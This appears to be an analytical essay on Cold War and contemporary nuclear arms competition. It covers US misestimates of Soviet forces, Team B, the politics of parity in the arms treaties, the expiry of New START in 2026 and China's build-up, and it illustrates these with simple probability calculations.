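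Soviet secrecy made the published writings even less reliable. Hines found two 1966 editions of a Soviet textbook on tactics, with the same title and editor. The open edition was mostly about nuclear war, while the secret one was entirely about fighting with conventional weapons under the threat of nuclear attack. He thinks Soviet officers cultivated a public image of readiness to use nuclear weapons so that NATO would expect a massive reply to any nuclear strike. Openly discussing how to avoid nuclear war would have weakened that threat.

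### Weapons for the war next door

American analysts often assumed that Soviet planners ranked weapons as Americans did. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* gives several examples from the National Intelligence Estimates. The United States cared most about weapons that could cross an ocean, so its analysts expected the Soviet Union to want those most too. In 1954 they predicted the Soviet Union would have 850 tanker aircraft by 1959 to refuel its medium bombers on the way to America, but it never acquired more than about 70.

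American intelligence agencies underestimated how many weapons the Soviet Union would build that could reach only Europe and Asia. In early 1960 they thought it needed about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles and would stop there, but it built 709. The agencies had counted the launchers already in place fairly accurately, so they had misjudged how many the Soviet leaders wanted. In 1963 they admitted "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale" and suggested that Soviet strategic thinking had fallen behind. But American and allied nuclear forces stood close to the Soviet border, and Soviet planners had good reason to make them priority targets.

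Soviet air defences puzzled the Americans in a similar way. Analysts measured them against the bombers of the Strategic Air Command, found them ineffective, and wondered why Moscow kept paying for them. Some, especially in the Air Force, wrongly guessed that the SA-5, an air defence missile, was meant to stop ballistic missiles. Soviet commanders also had to defend against the aircraft of NATO and other countries around their borders, which the American analysts had largely left out.

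### Forecasts that were too low

After the belief in a missile gap proved false in 1961, American analysts began to assume that Soviet leaders wanted only "a satisfactory deterrent". They reasoned that a few hundred protected intercontinental missiles would provide one, so they forecast that many, and later forecast somewhat more.

In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, who had criticised minimum deterrence in 1959, compared official American forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later built. He found that the forecasts had regularly predicted too few missiles. Garthoff's figures from the National Intelligence Estimates show the same pattern. These low forecasts are hard to reconcile with the belief that exaggerated estimates drove the whole competition. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, cites Wohlstetter's view that the term "arms race" is as misleading as it is informative.

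| Year of estimate | Forecast of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 400–700 in 1969 | 858 |
| 1964 | 400–700 in mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–1,000 in mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 in mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Even the Air Force, whose forecasts were usually the highest, predicted at most 900 launchers for 1970 in its dissent of 1964.

The analysts had assumed that Moscow held an American theory of deterrence, and they ignored what the United States was doing. Washington also said that it mainly wanted to deter, yet it had decided to deploy more than 1,000 land-based missiles and a large submarine force. Garthoff finds it hard to understand why the analysts did not expect Soviet leaders to want a similar surplus. A prediction that the Soviet Union would copy American purchases would have been more accurate.

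The same wrong assumption can produce both a low forecast and too much alarm later. In the Bayes example, the observer thinks a defensive rival would build a large force only 30 percent of the time, so he puts the chance of seeing one at 42 percent (0.18 + 0.24). If he used the correct figure of 80 percent, he would put that chance at 82 percent. His mistake makes him more likely to be surprised by a large force, and when one appears, he more than doubles his estimate of the probability that the rival is aggressive. Garthoff describes a similar sequence in Washington. Because the agencies had predicted too few missiles from 1963 to 1968, the actual build-up caused more concern, and analysts began to reconsider what Soviet leaders wanted.

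### Team B's charge

By the mid-1970s, several members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the official estimates were complacent. They proposed that outside experts with more sceptical views study the same secret data and write a competing estimate. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, refused, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. The result was Team B, the panel Pipes led.

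Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) names mirror-imaging as perhaps the gravest cause of error in the official estimates. The panel argued that the agencies relied too much on what satellites and other technical equipment could measure, neglected what Soviet officials wrote about strategy, and then assumed that Soviet motives matched American ones. Because Americans generally saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, the agencies, in the panel's view, supposed that Soviet leaders did too. The panel also blamed mirror-imaging for the beliefs that Soviet leaders wanted to shift money from weapons to civilian needs, planned defensively, and built weapons mainly in reaction to American programmes.

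Much of this criticism was sound. Hines's witnesses confirmed that Soviet leaders had wanted superiority and had not embraced vulnerability. They also said that internal pressures influenced the size of the Soviet arsenal more than American decisions did. Team B was also right that the agencies should not have treated deterrence and preparation for war as alternatives, since many Soviet officers thought that being ready to fight strengthened deterrence.

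But the panel's own conclusions went much further than its criticism. It said Soviet leaders had apparently concluded that they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that they were determined to gain as much superiority as possible. It thought the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

The panel measured Soviet needs by an American standard. Garthoff quotes its claim that the Soviet build-up "certainly exceeds any requirement for mutual deterrence". The American build-up had also been excessive by that standard. The Soviet Union added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers from 1968 to 1972, and the United States had added 1,060 in the previous five years.

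The panel also considered it ominous that it had found no sign of the Soviet Union developing a way to detect submarines without using sound. Under Bayes' rule, if finding such a programme would make an observer more suspicious, then looking for one and finding nothing must make him at least slightly less suspicious, because the beliefs he might hold after looking, weighted by how likely each result is, must average out to the belief he held before.

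The panel expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. The panel also predicted a mobile missile defence system that never appeared. It saw no sign that economic limits would restrain Soviet strategic forces, although Soviet leaders had just slowed their military spending. Garthoff judges that virtually all of the panel's criticisms were wrong. He is not a neutral judge, having argued publicly against Pipes in the 1970s, but the error in the bomber forecast is clear without relying on his opinion.

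### The accusation turned around

Hines thought that the people who complained most about mirror-imaging were the worst offenders, because they attributed to the Soviet Union the strategy they wanted for the United States. Some American strategists believed that their country should prepare to fight and survive a nuclear war in case deterrence failed. Saying so openly might have alarmed the public and given Moscow useful propaganda. It was safer to describe such a strategy as Soviet and ask why the United States had nothing similar. Hines thought almost every item in Team B's account of Soviet doctrine read like a recommendation for American policy.

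Hines's best evidence is an admission by an unnamed senior American strategist who had helped write this picture of the Soviet Union into the National Intelligence Estimates. The strategist said that he and his colleagues had been frustrated with policymakers who thought only about deterrence, and that this had influenced how eagerly they portrayed the Soviet Union as ready to fight. One such admission cannot show what the members of Team B were thinking.

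Hines also had a stake in the dispute. As a government analyst in the early 1980s, he had studied the SS-20, a mobile missile that could strike all of Europe. He argued that the Soviet Union wanted it to deter NATO from using nuclear weapons while Soviet conventional forces advanced. Analysts who believed in a Soviet "war-fighting" doctrine saw the SS-20 as preparation for nuclear war. Hines says that he had briefed for hours in Europe, but that intelligence managers who held this view cut his briefing for the Joint Chiefs of Staff to twelve minutes and removed almost all of its content.

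Even if Hines is right that strategists projected their own wishes onto Moscow, they may still have described it correctly. His better argument concerns the weapons. The United States had accurate warheads with fairly low yields, submarines that were hard to find, and communications good enough to order a limited strike. Soviet missiles were large and inaccurate, and Soviet officers doubted that launch orders would get through after an attack. Hines thinks that if deterrence had failed, Soviet leaders might have had to choose within minutes between surrender and catastrophe. On that evidence, the United States was better equipped to fight a limited nuclear war, and Soviet officers had some reason to wonder whether it intended to.

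### The "window of vulnerability"

Team B's view of Soviet aims became tied to a technical question, whether Soviet missiles could destroy American ones in their silos. In the late 1970s American commentators often assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of the American land-based missiles by firing only 210 of its own 1,400. Critics of arms control worried that an American president might not dare to retaliate after losing the only missiles accurate enough to hit Soviet silos. He could still destroy Soviet cities, but the Soviet Union would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return. The critics expected this danger to last from the early 1980s until new American missiles arrived later in the decade, and called the period a "window of vulnerability".

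Podvig's archival figures show how far the Americans overestimated Soviet accuracy. The table gives the circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the target within which half the warheads land.

| Soviet missiles | American estimate of CEP | CEP in Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| First missiles with independently targeted warheads, from 1974–75 | 470 metres at first; about 400 metres after 1976 | 650–700 metres |
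| Improved versions, from 1979 | 220–280 metres | 350–430 metres |

Team B challenged the estimate of 470 metres. The intelligence agencies resisted at first, but after 1976 they generally assumed about 400 metres. The true figure was at least 650 metres, so the new estimate was further off than the old one.

A more important error followed in October 1977, when the Soviet Union began to test improved versions of its missiles. American analysts apparently mistook these for a new generation, which they had not expected until the early or mid-1980s, and assumed the missiles were as accurate as they had forecast that generation to be. This mistake was about engineering schedules and had little to do with how Soviet leaders thought. The Soviet Union did not deploy missiles with a CEP of about 220 metres until 1988.

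A difference of 150 metres matters a great deal against silos. If a warhead destroys any silo within a lethal radius r, its chance of success is:

**1 − 0.5^((r ÷ CEP)²)**

Suppose that every warhead works and destroys a silo if it lands within 300 metres, an invented but plausible figure. The chance of destroying a silo is 63 percent if half the warheads land within 250 metres of their target (a CEP of 250 metres) and 32 percent with a CEP of 400. If the Soviet Union aimed two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, about 136 silos would survive at the accuracy the Americans feared, and about 459 at the accuracy the Soviet Union had actually achieved. Even the Soviet test results probably overstated the missiles' accuracy, because the test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres and American missile bases were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres away.

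In 1981 the American agencies estimated that a well-executed Soviet attack with two warheads per silo would destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman force. Podvig calculated that Soviet missiles barely reached that level in 1991.

The window would have been a poor time for a Soviet attack even if the estimates had been right. The agencies calculated in 1980 that American bombers and submarines could destroy more than 70 percent of Soviet economic value without the land-based missiles. In 1983 a presidential commission headed by Brent Scowcroft concluded that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible.

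Podvig also found a limit in Soviet plans that does not fit Team B's picture of an endless build-up. Around 1970 Soviet planners decided to increase the number of warheads on their land-based missiles to between 6,200 and 6,500 by the early 1980s and then hold it steady. In 1981–82 American agencies predicted that the total would reach about 10,000 by 1988, assuming that the Soviet Union would ignore the second strategic arms treaty. The ceiling shows that the planners were not simply building as much as they could, but it does not prove that Soviet aims were peaceful, since 6,500 accurate warheads would have been more than enough to attack 1,000 silos.

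### When assuming difference misleads

Team B was right that Soviet leaders did not think like American analysts, but it assumed instead that they expected to survive and win a nuclear war. That assumption misled Team B as badly as mirror-imaging, the assumption that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, had misled the intelligence agencies. Brezhnev trembled over a practice button in 1972, and he seems to have seen nuclear war much as an American president would have.

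Seeing the build-up could not correct a mistake like this. In the Bayes example, a defensive rival is almost as likely to build a large force (80 percent) as an aggressive one (90 percent), so an observer learns very little from seeing one. An observer who starts with a 20 percent belief that the rival is aggressive ends at 22 percent, and one who starts at 60 percent because he thinks the rival's leaders are unlike his own ends at 63 percent. Either observer could say that the build-up had confirmed his view, but his conclusion would come almost entirely from his starting belief.

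Assuming that the two sides thought alike would sometimes have given the right answer. Soviet leaders wanted a large surplus of missiles, as American leaders had, and they dreaded nuclear war. But they differed from the Americans in how they judged damage to a silo and in how much of their force they expected to be able to use after an attack. Analysts could not work out which beliefs the two sides shared from a general assumption that Russians were like or unlike Americans.

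Both assumptions also left out disagreement among Soviet leaders. Hines found that many American analysts picked out the Soviet statements that fitted their expectations and dismissed the rest as propaganda. The dispute between Grechko and Keldysh had left the Soviet Union with both a great many missiles and a costly programme to protect them, which looked to some Americans like a single plan for fighting and surviving a nuclear war.

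American analysts most needed to know what share of its missiles the Soviet Union expected to be able to launch after an attack. A very low share would have explained a very large force as defensive, since the Soviets would have needed many missiles to retaliate with a few. But revealing such a figure would also have shown Washington that a first strike might succeed, so Soviet leaders kept it secret, even though it might have done the most to reassure the Americans about Soviet aims.

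## The demand for equal numbers as a political signal

When the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating limits on their arsenals in 1969, they bargained mainly over missile launchers, which satellites could count, rather than over how many missiles would survive an attack. A launcher total is a poor measure of a country's ability to retaliate, but totals are easy to compare, and politicians in both countries used them to judge which side was ahead.

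Parity means rough equality of nuclear forces by some agreed or claimed measure. A government that cared only about deterring an attack on itself would have no reason to want parity for its own sake. The size of its rival's force would matter only because a larger force might destroy more of the government's weapons.

Governments also wanted parity for other reasons, including rank. In May 1972 President Nixon and Brezhnev signed a statement of principles that made equality a basis of their countries' relations and rejected attempts by either side to gain advantage at the other's expense. Soviet leaders prized the statement as American recognition that their country had equal standing. They could hardly have claimed that standing on economic grounds. According to an article from the early 1980s in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Soviet national output was 55 percent of American output, and the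 Soviet Union had competed successfully only in military power.

The United States also had to reassure its allies. It had promised to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons if necessary, and that promise was easier to believe while the United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, warned in 1977 that once the two superpowers' long-range forces cancelled each other out, Soviet advantages in Europe would matter more. Allied leaders could read the published totals even though they could not calculate how many American missiles would survive an attack.

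Numbers also affected bargaining and domestic politics. A negotiator can trade away only weapons that his country has or might plausibly build, and a president who signs an agreement that leaves his country with fewer weapons has to persuade voters that he has not lost. All these benefits depend on what other people believe about the numbers, so equal forces can be politically useful even if the weapons needed to reach equality would make no difference in a war.

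### The unequal limits of 1972

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement on offensive arms on the same day as the missile defence treaty. The agreement froze missile launchers for five years at roughly the number each country had built or was building. Either side could add submarine launchers, up to a limit, if it retired older launchers.

| Limits under the 1972 agreement | United States | Soviet Union |
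|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Launchers on submarines, after exchanges | 710 | 950 |
| Highest total, after exchanges | 1,710 | about 2,358 |

The Soviet Union could therefore have 38 percent more launchers than the United States. Nixon's officials argued that the freeze did not set the United States back, because it had no plans to add launchers in those five years, while the Soviet Union was adding them steadily. The agreement also left out heavy bombers, of which the United States had about three times as many. It did not limit multiple warheads, which the United States had begun to deploy in 1970, several years before the Soviet Union.

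Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, thought this compensation would not last. Soviet missiles were larger, and once Soviet engineers had learned to put several warheads on each, a lead in launchers could become a lead in warheads too. In September 1972 the Senate voted 56 to 35 for his amendment to the resolution approving the agreement. The amendment asked the President to seek a future treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces to levels "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union".

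Jackson was right that the American lead in warheads would shrink. But a treaty could meet the standard his amendment set for limits without improving the ability of American forces to survive or retaliate. The amendment did not legally bind the President, but a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so in practice later negotiators had to secure equal ceilings.

President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each country could have up to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. The Soviet Union had barely begun to deploy missiles with multiple warheads, so the ceiling left it room to add more than a thousand.

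The second strategic arms treaty, which President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, kept these figures and would have lowered the overall ceiling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. The Soviet Union would have had to give up about 250 launchers and bombers, and the United States 33. Critics still called the treaty unequal because it allowed the Soviet Union 308 launchers for very large missiles and the United States none. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote. The Senate never approved the treaty, though both governments broadly kept to its limits for several years.

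### "Essential equivalence" and "equal security"

James Schlesinger, Secretary of Defense from 1973 to 1975, called the American aim "essential equivalence". Neither side should have a clear overall lead, though the two forces did not have to match weapon for weapon. Harold Brown, who held the post under Carter, later set four conditions for it. The Soviet Union must not be able to use its forces for political pressure, the balance must remain stable in a crisis, American advantages must offset Soviet ones, and American forces must neither be nor look inferior.

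The last part of that test depended on what foreign governments, journalists and Soviet leaders thought, so American officials could not tell from calculations of damage whether the United States met it. They had to guess which numbers those observers were looking at.

Soviet negotiators spoke of "equality and equal security" and wanted to count every weapon that could strike the other superpower's territory, wherever it was based. This rule would have included the American aircraft stationed in Europe and Asia and on carriers, which negotiators called forward-based systems. It would have excluded the hundreds of Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe, because they could not reach the United States. American negotiators wanted to count only weapons of intercontinental range.

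Both definitions made some sense. A bomb does the same damage to Kyiv whether its aircraft took off from Nebraska or from England. But Soviet medium-range missiles threatened countries that the United States had promised to defend, so Washington could not treat them as irrelevant to its own security. Each side's definition also left out weapons in which that side was strong.

Which side led in submarine missile launchers depended on whether British and French submarines were counted. In May 1972 the Soviet delegation declared that the United States and its allies had 50 modern missile submarines with up to 800 launchers, 656 of them American. The Soviet starting figure under the agreement was 740 launchers. The United States, which counted only its own launchers, was therefore 84 behind, while by the Soviet count the Western countries were up to 60 ahead. Moscow claimed the right to build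 more submarines if Britain and France did, and Washington rejected the claim.

The dispute returned ten years later in talks on medium-range missiles in Europe. The Soviet leader Yuri Andropov offered to reduce the Soviet missiles there to 162, the number Britain and France had, if the United States deployed none of its new ones. Moscow considered this equal, but Washington saw it as 162 Soviet missiles to zero American ones, because Britain and France were not parties to the talks and kept their missiles for their own defence.

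### A different leader for each measure

The figures below describe the two arsenals around the time of the 1979 treaty. The launcher and bomber counts come from data the governments exchanged when they signed it, and the warhead figures are the official and estimated 1980 totals given earlier.

| Measure | United States | Soviet Union | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 | Soviet Union |
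| Launchers on submarines | 656 | 950 | Soviet Union |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 | United States |
| All launchers and bombers | 2,283 | 2,504 | Soviet Union |
| Launchers for missiles with multiple warheads | 1,046 | 752 | United States |
| Strategic warheads | 9,200 | 6,000 | United States |
| All warheads, including short-range | 24,104 | about 30,000 | Soviet Union |

The Soviet Union's most striking lead was in payload, the weight that a missile or bomber can deliver. Its land-based missiles could carry roughly four times as much as the American ones, and American critics of the arms talks feared that the Soviets would use the extra capacity for more warheads. But land-based missiles carried more than 70 percent of the total Soviet payload and only about 30 percent of the American, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

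If those shares are right, a lead of four to one in land-based missiles is a lead of about 1.7 to one for the whole force (4 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7). The Soviet concentration in land-based missiles was also a weakness. The magazine argued that the MX, a new and more accurate American missile, would eventually threaten most of the Soviet payload, while a Soviet attack on American silos threatened less than a third of the American payload.

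If each government had insisted on at least equality in every kind of launcher, both would have needed the same number of each. If each had caught up by building what it lacked, both would have had 1,398 land-based launchers, 950 on submarines and 573 bombers, a total of 2,921. The United States would have had to add 638 and the Soviet Union 417, even though neither had become more vulnerable.

Governments did not follow that rule consistently. Brown's version of essential equivalence allowed a lead in one measure to make up for a lag in another. This left room for agreement but also for endless argument, because nobody could show how many bombers offset a heavy missile. A politician who wanted more weapons could always point to a measure on which his country was behind.

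### Soviet leaders and the belief that no balance lasts

Soviet interviewees told Hines that their leaders had wanted more than equality. Vitalii Tsygichko, the military modeller, said that after the Soviet Union reached parity in the early 1970s, the political leadership sought superiority. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons production, supported this aim. By his account, the government officially adopted the idea of parity only after 1985. General Danilevich of the General Staff agreed that the Soviet Union had sought superiority, "just as the U.S." had, and added that this showed more often in the quantity of its weapons than in their quality.

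Aleksei Kalashnikov, of the Strategic Rocket Forces, thought the effort had partly succeeded. He claimed that the Soviet Union led in number of launchers, missile range, warhead yield and silo protection. The last claim is doubtful, because many Soviet silos were still weak in 1985.

Hines infers from Danilevich's remarks that Soviet leaders did not expect parity to last. In their view, one side or the other was always pulling ahead, so a country that stopped trying to lead would soon be seriously behind. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, had understood them the same way.

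A government with this belief wants a lead even if it has no plans to exploit one. Suppose that new technology and failed projects shift the balance unpredictably over ten years, with a standard deviation equal to 10 percent of the rival's force. A country that aims for equality will end up behind half the time. To reduce the risk to one in ten, it must aim to be about 13 percent ahead. If its rival reasons the same way, each aims to be 13 percent ahead of the other, and they cannot both succeed.

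American officials disagreed about Soviet aims at the time. Brown thought Soviet leaders accepted parity because more weapons would add little to their capability. Schlesinger thought their new missiles, which could threaten American silos, went beyond parity. The article in Air & Space Forces Magazine took a position between them, arguing that Moscow would welcome superiority but had not sought it and did not expect to keep it, because the United States could outproduce and outinvent the Soviet Union whenever it chose to.

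The interviews contradict the article on what Soviet leaders wanted, but not on what they could sustain. Soviet leaders had agreed in 1979 to give up about 250 launchers and bombers, and Podvig found that their planners had capped the number of land-based warheads. They probably wanted to be ahead and would have taken any lead they could get within the limits of money and industry that they recognised. Hines doubts that American restraint would have stopped them at parity.

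### Whether superiority brought political gains

At a press conference in Moscow in July 1974, Henry Kissinger asked, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" He also asked what anyone could do with it. If a larger arsenal helps a government get its way in disputes, matching a rival may be worth the money even when fewer weapons would deter an attack.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in "Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter" (1979) that once two countries can both retaliate, the one with more weapons still cannot protect its cities. Both would lose almost everything in a war, so a crisis favours the government that cares more about the issue and will run a greater risk for it. Extra missiles do not change how much a government cares or how much risk it will accept. Some people said that superiority mattered because leaders believed it did. Jervis replied that beliefs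 can change, and that American officials who kept announcing that their country was behind were teaching others to see it as weak.

In 1982, six of President Kennedy's former advisers, including McNamara and Bundy, drew a similar lesson from the Cuban missile crisis, writing that it illustrated "not the significance but the insignificance of nuclear superiority". They had taken part in the American deliberations, but their testimony covers only that side. The United States also had overwhelming conventional forces around Cuba, so the crisis alone cannot show which advantage persuaded Khrushchev to withdraw the missiles.

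Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, accepted in 2013 that crises are contests in running risks, but argued that superiority changes how much risk a leader will run. A simple calculation shows where he and Jervis part. Suppose a leader gains V by winning a crisis, gains nothing by backing down and loses L if war breaks out. Standing firm is worthwhile if the probability of war is below:

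**V ÷ (V + L)**

With V at 5 and L at 100, the leader should accept a risk of up to 4.8 percent. If a larger arsenal could destroy enough enemy weapons to halve the loss, the figure would rise to 9.1 percent, the same as if the stake doubled. If it cut the loss only from 100 to 90, the figure would rise only to 5.3 percent. Superiority in numbers therefore helps only if it greatly reduces the damage a country would suffer, and Jervis denied that it could.

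Kroenig tested his argument on 26 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents in crises between 1945 and 2001. He counted each pair once from each side, which gave 52 observations. The state with more warheads achieved its aims in 14 of 26 cases (54 percent), and the state with fewer in 4 of 26 (15 percent).

The difference is large, but the sample is small. If the 18 victories came from 18 different pairs, and superiority made no difference, the stronger side would win 14 or more of them about 1.5 percent of the time. If historians reclassified just three of those victories as wins for the weaker side, the stronger side would have 11, and it would win at least that many by chance 24 percent of the time. Some pairs also came from the same crisis, so the cases are not fully independent. The states with more warheads often had stronger economies and conventional forces too. Kroenig tried to adjust for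 such differences statistically, but 26 pairs are too few to separate their effects very well from the effect of nuclear superiority.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a different conclusion in the same journal that year. They studied more than 200 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one state threatened force to make another change its behaviour. Nuclear-armed states succeeded in about 20 percent of their attempts and other states in about 32 percent. After adjusting for other differences, Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear weapons gave no advantage. They reasoned that nuclear weapons cannot seize territory, and that a threat to destroy cities over a territorial dispute is hard to believe.

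The two studies measured different things. Kroenig compared larger with smaller arsenals when both sides had nuclear weapons, and he counted it as a win when a state successfully defended what it already had. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked only at demands for change, many of them against countries without nuclear weapons. A larger arsenal might help a state keep what it has without helping it take more. A nuclear power may also get its way on easy matters without making a threat, which would leave only the hard cases in the data.

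Together, the studies give weak support for the idea that a large lead helps in a crisis between nuclear powers, and none for the idea that a country with 2,283 launchers and bombers suffers politically when its rival has 2,504. Air & Space Forces Magazine credited the shift in the balance of power during the 1970s with allowing a more ambitious Soviet policy in Angola, Ethiopia and Afghanistan. But it argued that for this purpose the Soviet Union needed only enough nuclear force to neutralise the American nuclear threat. An acknowledged Soviet lead might even have backfired by provoking the United States to rearm.

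### The end of New START

In 2010 Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START, the last treaty to set equal ceilings for the United States and Russia. It limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and, according to The Moscow Times' *US and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires* (2026), 1,550 deployed warheads. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

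In September 2025, Vladimir Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's central limits for another year after the treaty expired. President Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the United States never formally answered. Trump said he wanted a better treaty. A few days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

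Each government then complained about a measure on which it was behind. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, called Russia's lead in short-range nuclear weapons an "intolerable disadvantage". Moscow wanted to count NATO's combined arsenal, according to the Russian state outlet RT's *El mundo lleva meses en un vacío nuclear* (2026). China has refused three-way reduction talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

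The warhead figures in the next table are estimates for January 2026 from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). The missile and bomber counts come from *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) and date from 2022 for the United States and Russia and from 2025 for China.

| Measure | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads available for use | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Warheads including retired ones | 5,042 | 5,420 | 620 |
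| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | perhaps 34 |
| Warheads for long-range forces | 3,500 | about 2,600 | no separate figure |
| Warheads for short-range forces | 200 | about 1,800 | no separate figure |
| Deployed long-range missiles and bombers | 659 | 540 | about 492 |

Russia has the most warheads in total, while the United States has the most for long-range forces. China has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either, although some are empty silos. Adding Britain's 225 warheads and France's 290 to the American total gives 4,215, still slightly below Russia's total.

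The reserves are less equal than the deployed forces. The United States has about 1,830 long-range warheads in storage and Russia about 810, so the United States could eventually put more back on missiles and bombers. But Russia may be able to load its smaller reserve faster. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could sprint ahead if both sides began to add warheads.

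The two countries had stopped on-site inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Even the old ceiling of 1,550 is therefore hard to check. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia has 1,596 warheads on its long-range missiles, slightly above that ceiling, but their estimate is too uncertain to show whether Russia has kept its promise. In *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, Albertson (2026) argues that a new treaty should focus on inspections and shared information instead of numerical limits.

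By August there was no dialogue between the two governments, according to a source quoted in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no negotiations on limits. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, expects both American and Russian deployments to rise, according to its *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

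### China's build-up

For decades China kept a small arsenal and stored its warheads apart from its missiles. It is now adding weapons faster than any other country. American officials expect it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would still be about a quarter of the American or Russian stockpile. The Chinese government says it keeps its forces at the minimum national security requires and would not use nuclear weapons first.

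That minimum could have risen without a change in Chinese aims if Chinese planners had come to doubt that their force would survive. Milne also modelled nuclear exchanges between China and the United States. She found in 2017 that each could devastate the other, but that the American advantage in numbers would let the United States reduce its losses under some conditions. The American and Chinese experts she interviewed were unsure that mutual vulnerability would last.

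Missile defence adds to the problem. If 10 percent of a force of 300 warheads survives an attack, 80 percent of the survivors work and half of those get past the defences, 12 arrive. With 1,000 warheads and the same rates, 40 arrive. A government that wanted to be sure of a few dozen explosions could therefore more than triple its arsenal purely for retaliation. The United States is now planning a much larger defence, called Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion.

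Some of what China has built fits this explanation well. It is putting solid-fuelled missiles, which crews can launch quickly, into silos. It has also put at least three early-warning satellites into orbit. By American estimates, these can detect a missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Together, the missiles and satellites would allow China to launch before its silos were hit. A government interested only in display would have less need for the satellites.

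Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) that Chinese leaders came to see a large arsenal as a way to make the United States respect China and accept its rise. In his account, they thought visible strength would persuade Washington to stop trying to contain China, and they did not base the build-up on a careful estimate of what retaliation requires.

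Zhao's explanation accounts for the speed of the build-up and for how little the government has said about its purpose. It also resembles the Soviet wish for recognition in 1972. But it is hard to test, because the same silos would serve China whether it wanted equal rank or feared for its missiles. China's refusal to negotiate is also consistent with both motives, since an agreement could fix it in third place and require it to reveal where its missiles are.

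If China mainly fears for its retaliatory force, American limits on missile defence and on weapons that can destroy silos should slow the build-up, and Chinese planners would feel safe with some particular number of warheads. If Chinese leaders mainly want to be treated as equals, such limits would slow it less, and the number of warheads they want depends on how many the United States and Russia have. Both motives probably matter, and officers and political leaders may well weigh them differently.

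### Three countries and one rule

Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, has said that any future arms control must reflect that the United States faces two nuclear peers, RFE/RL reports. Some Americans conclude that their country needs to match Russia and China combined. Russia has insisted on equality with the United States for more than fifty years, and the two demands cannot both be met while China has any nuclear weapons.

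Let a, b and c be the numbers of warheads held by countries A, B and C. Country A insists on at least as many as the other two together, and B insists on at least as many as A:

**a ≥ b + c and b ≥ a**

Since b is at least a, the first condition requires a to be at least a + c, which is possible only if c is zero. The size of the arsenals makes no difference, so A and B cannot solve the problem by both building more or both making cuts.

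If the United States and Russia try to meet their demands by building more warheads, the totals rise without end. The table starts from the 2026 stockpiles and assumes China stays at 620 warheads. In each round, the United States first matches Russia and China together, and Russia then responds. In the last two columns, Russia also matches Britain and France, which adds 515 warheads to its requirement.

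| Round | United States | Russia, matching the United States | United States | Russia, matching the United States, Britain and France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3,700 | 4,400 | 3,700 | 4,400 |
| 1 | 5,020 | 5,020 | 5,020 | 5,535 |
| 2 | 5,640 | 5,640 | 6,155 | 6,670 |
| 3 | 6,260 | 6,260 | 7,290 | 7,805 |

After the first round, each round adds 620 warheads to both arsenals in the first case and 1,135 in the second. If China's arsenal grew to 1,000 warheads, the increases would be 1,000 and 1,515.

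The problem disappears if A accepts a fixed fraction of the combined total. If A wants only 80 percent of what B and C have together, and B still matches A, both can stop at four times C's force. Each would have 2,480 warheads if China had 620, or 4,000 if China had 1,000. If A wants 90 percent, the multiple rises to nine, so a small change in how much inferiority A will tolerate greatly changes the result. If China also demanded equality with each of the other two, the United States would have to accept half of its rivals' combined total.

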